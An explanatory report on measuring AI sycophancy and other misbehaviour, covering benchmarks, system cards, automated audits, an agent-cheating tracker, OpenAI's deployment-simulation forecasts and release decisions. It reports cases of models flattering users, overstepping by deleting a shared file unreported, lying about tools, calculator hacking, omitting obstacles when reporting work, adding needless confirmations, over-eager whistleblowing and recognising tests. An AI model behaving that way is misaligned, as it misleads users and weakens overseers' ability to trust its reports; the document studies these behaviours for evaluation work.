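- moral sycophancy: siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking

For the first three, GPT-4o marked each answer as showing the behaviour (1) or not (0). A model's score is the average difference between its marks, *s*, and those of human answers to the same *N* requests:

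$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do. The researchers tested 11 models between March and September 2025, all of them now superseded. On 3,027 requests for general advice, the averages were:

| Behaviour | Chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
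| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The gap was about as large on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The posts were chosen because the forum had blamed the writer. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, as it validated these writers about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often. On another 3,777 statements with doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.

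Some of this may not be sycophancy. A married woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making friends. A person suggested a mothers' group, while DeepSeek's model began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal. The test counts this reassurance as validation sycophancy, although it is probably true and may have helped her, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Internet commenters are also often blunter than a good adviser would be.

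*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, also counted as sycophancy advice to cope with a situation instead of changing it. The final version dropped that category, so an ELEPHANT score means little unless we know which version produced it.

### One conflict, told from both sides

The moral part of the test checks whether a model finds both parties to a conflict not at fault, so it doesn't depend on how people phrase their advice. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. The models read each version separately and could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. On average, they cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama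 3 8B.

A model that answered at random would clear both parties 25% of the time, so the best three did better than chance and the others worse. But a model can clear both parties without siding with the user, either because it is lenient with everybody or because each party's account leaves out the damaging details. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be involved. If the models had been siding with the user, they should then have cleared both parties much less often. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose slightly for a larger Llama model. Much of the 48% therefore probably comes from leniency or one-sided stories, and less from a tendency to please the user.

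That is still a fault in an adviser. If the café owner and her brother each describe their quarrel to the same chatbot, it may side with both of them.

### Do preference datasets reward it?

Cheng and colleagues also graded answers in preference datasets that developers use to train chatbots. For 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred answers were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, the gaps were one percentage point for validation and six for indirectness.

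These differences are statistically significant but small, like most of the preferences for flattery measured elsewhere. One of the advice datasets, UltraFeedback, records a language model's preferences instead of people's. Preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing about equally often, so these preferences don't explain why chatbots so rarely challenge an assumption.

### Sycophancy scores in system cards

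OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, but it reported one in the GPT-5 system card that August. It ran the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might prompt a sycophantic answer. Lower scores were better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the reasoning version scored 0.040.

OpenAI then compared the fast version with GPT-4o in early A/B tests, using a random sample of answers to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast version's answers to free users and 75% less common in its answers to paying users. This is close to the 64% fall on the fixed messages, which is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the test. An A/B test can therefore measure a behaviour if somebody grades the answers, instead of only counting thumbs and visits. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates,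 so we don't know how much sycophancy remained.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so its tests may miss the same problems as the training reward. *ELEPHANT* provides a partial check because it uses its own definitions of sycophancy.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Clears both parties to a conflict | 40% | 22% |
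| Validation in general advice, compared with people | 56 points more | 44 points more |
| Leaves a doubtful assumption unchallenged | 84% | 95% |

The two sources may have used different versions of the models, but GPT-5 improved on three of these measures and got worse on the fourth, where it had the highest rate of all 11 models. If the café owner wrote "I know this plan will work", GPT-5 might praise her less than GPT-4o did but still not ask how she knows. An earlier test by other researchers, which measured agreement with beliefs that users state outright, ranked GPT-4o and Gemini in the opposite order. A developer that wants to report less sycophancy therefore has some choice of which kind to measure.

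The GPT-5 card also shows that such tests can expose faults users can't see. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often the models gave deceptive answers. The older reasoning model o3 did so 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tools that a task required, the rates were 61% and 11%. A user who didn't know the tools had failed would have seen only a plausible answer.

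### Audits with a simulated user

An automated audit, like OpenAI's newer tests for users in distress, has a second language model play the user and a third read the finished conversation and score it. Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a woman who plans to quit her job and grows more certain each time the chatbot agrees. The second model then writes the woman's messages, invents the results of any tools the chatbot uses, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach.

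In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. One of the findings was a behaviour that few people would think to write a fixed test for. Models given information about an employer's supposed misconduct sometimes tried to report it even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

Petri is built to explore many behaviours at once. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a description of a single behaviour, generates many new situations that might provoke it, and reports how often and how strongly it appears. Sycophancy towards delusional users was one of the first four behaviours Anthropic measured with Bloom. Anthropic's system cards also report sycophancy scores from its automated audits.

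These audits can follow a conversation for dozens of turns at little cost. But the auditing model is meant to provoke faults, which most users are not trying to do, so the resulting rates estimate prevalence no better than those from difficult fixed prompts. The simulated café owner may also write more neatly, or give in sooner, than the real one would.

### How often agents cheat

Votes are least informative about agents, because users may see only an agent's final report. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted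 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report, so a user who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
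| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are far larger than those at the top of a preference ranking. The order of the best models is less certain, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but an error of that size would not put Gemini 3.8 Flash level with GPT-6.2 Astra. The 25 scenarios also can't represent everything people ask agents to do.

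Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't check whether each scenario's definition of cheating is sensible. It pays for the public tests itself, according to Faisal, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### When the grader is wrong

*ELEPHANT*'s researchers had three people label 450 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the majority at least 83% of the time on each of the three behaviours it graded. Whether that is good enough depends on how common the behaviour is. If *q* is the true rate, *c* the share of real cases that the grader catches and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then:

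$$\text{measured rate} = qc + (1-q)f$$

Suppose the grader is right 83% of the time on both kinds of answer, so *c* is 0.83 and *f* is 0.17. True rates of 10% and 80% would appear as 24% and 70%, and the difference would still be obvious. True rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 17.7% and 18.3%, and almost all the flagged answers would be false alarms. Errors of this kind would make *ELEPHANT*'s large gaps between chatbots and people look smaller than they are. They could create such gaps only if GPT-4o judged writing by chatbots and writing by people by different standards.

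For rarer behaviours, people can review every case that the grader flags. The US standards agency NIST did this when it looked for successful cheating by agents in old test records. This review removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the grader missed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many cases its grader missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found. It still treats its cheating rates as minimums.

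However, human labels aren't always the better standard. OpenAI used a grader to find factual errors, and people agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

### Overcorrection

A chatbot that found fault with every business plan would get a perfect score on the test with 300 flawed budgets. It would be useless to a café owner whose budget was sound, and she might stop listening before it found a real problem.

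Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to reduce sycophancy. When they told models to be less validating, less indirect or less accepting of the user's framing, the models dropped those behaviours even where they were appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" did not fix this. GPT-4o then accepted the user's framing in about 2% of requests for general advice, compared with 60% for people, and its rate of validation rose from 78% to 93%.

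Training worked better but could overcorrect. Llama 3 8B was trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred one validated the user only where a person had. Before training, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did. Afterwards, it validated them 12 points less often than people did. Similar training on framing had little effect.

The comparison with people revealed these failures because it allows scores below zero. A test that reports only how often a model is sycophantic needs a second set of prompts in which the user deserves agreement. For the café owner's chatbot, the second set could be another 300 budgets, these with no serious flaw, and the test would count how often the chatbot invents one.

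### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as with real users. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. For example, a budget with exactly one glaring omission may look like a test, and a model that recognises it as one may be more careful than usual.

Evaluation awareness seems to be a growing problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already added, in a correction to the earlier model's system card, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Low failure rates deserve more doubt than high ones, since a model that cheats in 60% of runs when it may suspect a test is unlikely to be honest when it doesn't suspect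 one. Checking live answers, as was done for GPT-5, avoids much of this problem because the people in those conversations really wanted help.

### Faults that nobody has named

A low rate of one problem behaviour is weak evidence of a low rate of another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, yet Mowshowitz reports that in OpenAI's own tests it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI found these omissions because it measured them separately. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was still working out how to measure emotional dependence and mental distress. It added tests for both only that October, during work with more than 170 mental health experts.

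People have to notice a fault before they can define it, and hands-on expert testing is mainly useful for that first step. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who know its rules for model behaviour well but also rely on judgement and taste. They have no fixed list of prompts, so a tester who finds a reply oddly warm can ask the same thing in a colder tone, state the opposite opinion, or go back to the previous version and compare.

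This kind of testing usually misses rare faults because it covers only a few dozen conversations. Staff who work with chatbots every day may stop noticing habits that a newcomer would notice, and few of them will write like a person in a crisis. Two testers may also disagree, and the testing doesn't produce a rate that could settle the disagreement.

A developer can turn a tester's impression into a test. If a tester reports that the new version seems too eager to agree, colleagues can collect the replies that gave that impression, write down what they have in common, and run the old and new versions on a few hundred similar messages. The results may show that the impression was wrong, or that only the style changed.

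## Can replaying real conversations predict behaviour before release?

A test with 300 flawed budgets can show which of two chatbots misses more flaws, but not how often either will praise a bad plan in ordinary use. A developer can estimate that before release by replaying people's past conversations with the old model and generating replies from the new one. OpenAI described such a method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. The method predicted the direction of most large changes in behaviour, but a few of its forecasts were badly wrong, and OpenAI's study did not track sycophancy.

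### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the café owner tells the old model that she will hand in her notice on Friday. OpenAI could cut the conversation after that message, remove the old model's reply and everything that followed, and have the new model write a reply that she never sees. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
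2. Have the new model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has defined yet.
4. Write grading instructions for each known or newly found behaviour, freeze them, and count how many answers the grader flags.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

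A random sample of real conversations contains each subject about as often as users raise it, so the method needs no correction for the mix of questions. If a grader flags 30 of 100,000 replayed answers, the predicted rate is 30 per 100,000.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented tool results and claims to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

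The replays were compared with a test that OpenAI already used, a set of challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

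Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had given a bad answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the gap is smaller, with the replays right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the replays were right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

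Most forecasts of the rates themselves were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or about 7. But the results for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these examples show:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
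|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. For the last three behaviours, it predicted lower rates than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rates were higher.

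### The guess that nothing will change

OpenAI publicly registered three predictions in advance. The results did not support the main one, which was that replays would forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

The registered test scored each forecast by how probable it made the real count. If the forecast rate is *p* and the behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* answers, the loss is:

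$$\text{loss} = -\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

The replay had a lower (better) loss than the simple guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Three behaviours largely determined this result. The replay did better on lying about tools but worse by a similar amount on fabricated facts, and its higher loss on calculator hacking left its average worse than the guess's.

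OpenAI's explanation is that many rates hardly changed, so using the previous rate as the guess was often nearly right. The replay came closer than that guess for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less.

Before a release, though, a developer can't know which rates will change, only which forecasts differ from the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five had the direction of change right, and the other three predicted falls in behaviours that became more common. Comparing replays of both models, as the researchers did to predict directions, is safer because errors that affect both cancel out.

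OpenAI registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The figures in the table are therefore fair forecasts, but they came too late to inform the launch. The March forecasts did not beat the simple guess either.

### Calculator hacking

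In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. A user who got the right sum this way would have no reason to vote against the answer.

This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period. When the researchers later replayed an older model's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit found it. The original conversations didn't need to contain the fault, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its new answers. A replay before release would therefore have given OpenAI a chance to fix it.

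The researchers call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They also already knew the fault existed. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, but it could reliably detect only behaviours that occurred at least about once in 35,000 answers. That figure assumes the audit can detect any behaviour that appears ten times in the sample.

It was easier to find the fault than to forecast how often it would occur. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and messages were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the replay software. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

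The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replay generated answers through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this. Tools are harder to reproduce because an agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, giving the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses. A judge then saw a real and a replayed continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. The judge picked the wrong one in 11.6% of cases when the simulating model lacked this extra information and 49.5% when the model had it, close to the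 50% expected from guessing.

### Do models recognise a replay as a test?

Replayed messages come from real users, so they contain few signs of a test. The researchers measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
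| The model's reasoning mentions that someone may be testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The difference is very large, but the traditional tests in this comparison were easy to recognise. They included competition mathematics, programming benchmarks and invented scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. OpenAI says that many of its targeted tests use real messages and don't have this problem. The results are therefore good evidence for using real conversations, but they don't show that replays are harder to recognise than targeted tests made from them.

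The first measure also shows only that a model can spot a test when asked, not that it was thinking about one while answering. The other two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files can make a model suspicious, which may explain why the rates were slightly lower in replays than in real use.

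Newer models may behave differently from GPT-5.2. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often in its reasoning that it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. We therefore can't tell from the GPT-5.2 figures whether Astra would notice a replay, especially one with invented tool responses.

### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misaligned behaviour with those in real use. In the main study of three of these models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own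 recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations predate that model by more than a year. These conversations worked much less well for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, where the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. They are also of little use for studying problems that build up slowly, because about two-thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

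Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

A public collection of conversations, such as WildChat, also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat messages to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because WildChat reveals something about serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's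 models.

### What the replays leave out

Sycophancy was not among the 20 behaviours. The closest were encouraging emotional reliance, for which the forecast was too low by a factor of about 3, and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, for which it was too low by a factor of about 1.7. A developer could add a grader for sycophancy, since the method works with any behaviour that a grader can detect. But the study began with GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether a replay would have detected the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

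Each replay also contains only one new answer. The café owner wrote her earlier messages in response to the old model, and she might have written very different ones if the new model had been flattering her for weeks. In an invented example, the new model endorses a bad plan in 10% of its answers to people who still have doubts and 40% of its answers to people who feel certain. In conversations with the old model, 5% of people feel certain, but the new model's flattery would raise that to 20%.

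$$\text{replay: } 0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 11.5\%$$

$$\text{real use: } 0.80 \times 10\% + 0.20 \times 40\% = 16\%$$

The replay would underestimate the problem even if the software and the grader were perfect.

For GPT-5.4, differences between the old and new conversations caused much smaller errors than the replay software did. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a model with a very different manner could change what users write much more. The researchers also tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments. But their graders judged only the last answer, so they could have missed harm that builds up over many answers that are each acceptable.

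The researchers' sample leaves out people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, developers' applications and any conversation with an attached file. If the café owner uploads her budget as a spreadsheet, the replay won't include that conversation. People may also choose a temporary chat because the subject is private.

Faulty grading is harder to notice, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. If a grader misses half the cases both times, the two figures will agree, but both will be half the true rate. The rates also depend on how each category is defined. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are false, so it would not include an outdated tax threshold that the model gave the café owner by mistake.

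Graders that rely on a model's reasoning may also become less effective. OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a behaviour that occurred once in 200,000 messages would still appear about 13,000 times a day. One possible remedy is to replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for oversampling them. OpenAI has since introduced a sampling method called LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find the conversations most worth grading.

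OpenAI already uses replays as one check among several. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break the company's harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *How we measure alignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in December, still includes deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

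### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and extends access if no serious problem appears. The developer can then see how people respond to the new model's own answers, which a replay can't show. A small first stage also limits how many people a faulty model can harm. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, starting with 1% of weekly users would have exposed only about five million people.

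OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. It added an internal stage for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access before more staff could use it as a coding agent. The public launch began with a limited number of organisations, and OpenAI planned to give the model to paying ChatGPT users within days.

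A few days of testing is enough to find a fault that shows up in many conversations, but not to learn whether someone regrets leaving a job. Early partners may also be a poor sample, because companies that test a model on their own work may seldom ask it whether to end a relationship or stop taking medication.

The A/B test in April 2025 was a small first stage of release, but OpenAI measured whether users liked the flattering model, so the test did not stop its wider release. A staged release helps only if the developer also checks the answers for faults, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in its early A/B tests of GPT-5.

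Keeping some users on the old model also makes the results easier to interpret. In the replay study, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this variation. If harmful answers increase after a release, a developer needs a comparison group from the same weeks to tell whether the new model caused the increase.

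### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release can cover far more conversations than any earlier test, but it detects faults only after they have reached users.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for faults that nobody has defined. Language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT caused it, and group similar cases. Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec.

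In one case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same kind of offer until the user asked it to stop. Any one of those replies would have looked harmless in a side-by-side comparison. The method also found faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, and it detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

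Looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsens is a poor way to find flattery. The café owner may grow more cheerful with every reply until her savings run out. To find conversations like hers, a developer has to grade a random sample regardless of how users feel, as Anthropic did in its study of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all public use in which the model calls tools. This should help detect agents that exceed their instructions or misreport their work. But a conversation about quitting a job may involve no tool calls, and then this monitoring wouldn't cover it.

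Outsiders depend on the developer to publish what it finds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misalignment, and included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

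## What should decide a release when users like a model and testers do not?

In April 2025, OpenAI let good results from users outweigh its testers' doubts about a model and released it. Afterwards it promised that faults in a model's behaviour could block a release. A developer can combine users' approval with its other scores, so that popularity can make up for a fault, or it can refuse to release any model with a fault above a set limit, however much people like it.

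### One set of results, two decisions

Suppose a developer tests a new version of the café owner's chatbot. It wins 56% of comparisons with the old version and does slightly better at mathematics and programming, but it more often misses the fatal flaw in a set of 300 business plans. To get a weighted score, the developer multiplies each change in percentage points, *x*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

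$$S = \sum_i w_i\,x_i$$

| Result | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of 56% against the old version | +6 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Mathematics and programming, up from 80% to 83% | +3 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| Missed flaws, up from 6% to 14% | −8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| **Total** | | | **+2.3** |

The total is above zero, so the developer releases the new version. With a blocking rule, the developer decides before testing that no version may miss more than, say, 10% of the flaws. The new version misses 14%, so the developer holds it back whatever its other scores are.

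With these weights, the new version could miss up to 25% of the flaws and still get a positive total. If it won 60% of its comparisons, it could miss 35%. Flattery is a particular problem because it can raise the win rate that offsets it. Giving missed flaws a weight of 0.5 would barely stop this release, and one more percentage point on the win rate would reverse the decision.

A blocking rule can stop a good model or pass a bad one by chance. With 300 plans and a limit of 10%, a version that misses 8% of such flaws in the long run has about a 9% chance of failing the test, and one that misses 12% has about a 16% chance of passing. False alarms become more likely as limits are added. If a harmless model faces 20 independent limits and has a 5% chance of failing each by chance, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

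The harm from a mistake depends partly on which model people use in the meantime. If the old version is adequate, wrongly blocking an update only delays an improvement by a few weeks, while wrongly releasing one may lead somebody to give up a salary. But the old version may be worse than the update. The October 2025 version of GPT-5, for example, scored 92.6% on OpenAI's test for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, far above the August version. A rigid requirement of 95% would have kept the August version in use. A blocking rule therefore needs an exception for a model that misses the limit but is clearly safer than the one it replaces.

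Testers' impressions are harder to fit into such a rule, because nobody can compare "slightly off" with a limit. One solution is to postpone the release until someone has worked out what bothered the testers and measured it.

### Users' choice or staff judgement

One argument for following users' preferences is that adults should be free to choose a warm assistant. Altman wrote in August 2025 that "there isn't one model that works for everyone", according to VentureBeat. The same article quotes a Reddit user who accepted that GPT-5 was much better for research and programming but preferred GPT-4o for inventing stories and characters. Staff who mostly write code might not notice what such a user would lose by switching to GPT-5.

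Staff testers are also hard to hold to account. They judge partly by taste, and users don't choose them or hear their reasons. A few employees who dislike a model's style, such as its use of exclamation marks, could in principle hold back a release that millions of people would enjoy.

Ordinary users also exposed the April 2025 fault within days. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that they posted many examples on social media. OpenAI concluded that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone. But users in its A/B test had seemed to like the same model. People exposed the fault by posting whole answers and discussing them, which a rating doesn't let them do.

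The April flattery was also unusually obvious. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Users would be much less likely to notice the flattery that remained.

The main argument for blocking a release is that people may like an answer at first but not approve of it after some thought. When ChatGPT called Goldman's material "amazing" and "a game-changer", she enjoyed it until she wondered whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. A thumbs-up button would have recorded only her first reaction. Willison warned in the same article that people might base important decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in VentureBeat, argues that people want self-destructive things and that companies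 have strong incentives to supply them.

Harm can also fall on people who have no vote, such as the employees the café owner hires and then can't pay, or on a small minority of users, such as people with delusions. An adult's right to choose a warm assistant doesn't settle these cases, because the employees never agreed to the risk and most voters never see the dangerous answers.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compares releasing a model that has failed its safety tests to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comment concerns AI agents. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot's manner, because many people want a warmer chatbot, unlike faulty brakes, which nobody wants.

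Developers can avoid part of this dispute by letting users choose a model's tone while holding every option to the same standard for sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5 four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) and said all of them met its internal standard for sycophancy. Such a standard protects users only from the forms of sycophancy that OpenAI's tests can detect.

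### How GPT-4o was replaced and came back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period. The older models disappeared as soon as an account received the new one (Willison, 2025). Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. By 12 August it was back in their menus by default.

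At users' request, OpenAI restored a model that, in its own tests, was nearly three times as sycophantic as the fast version of GPT-5. The company had promised in May to block new launches over a model's behaviour, but that promise didn't cover bringing back an old model.

The protest shows that some people valued GPT-4o highly, but not that they valued its flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April version more than three months earlier, and people said they missed the model's warmth and creativity. They had also lost a familiar tool overnight, which would have annoyed many of them however it behaved. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the protest from a win rate, because a vote counts the same whether somebody slightly prefers a model or would cancel a subscription over it.

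GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model 15 days later, on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers liked its conversational style and needed more time to move creative work to other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second user revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

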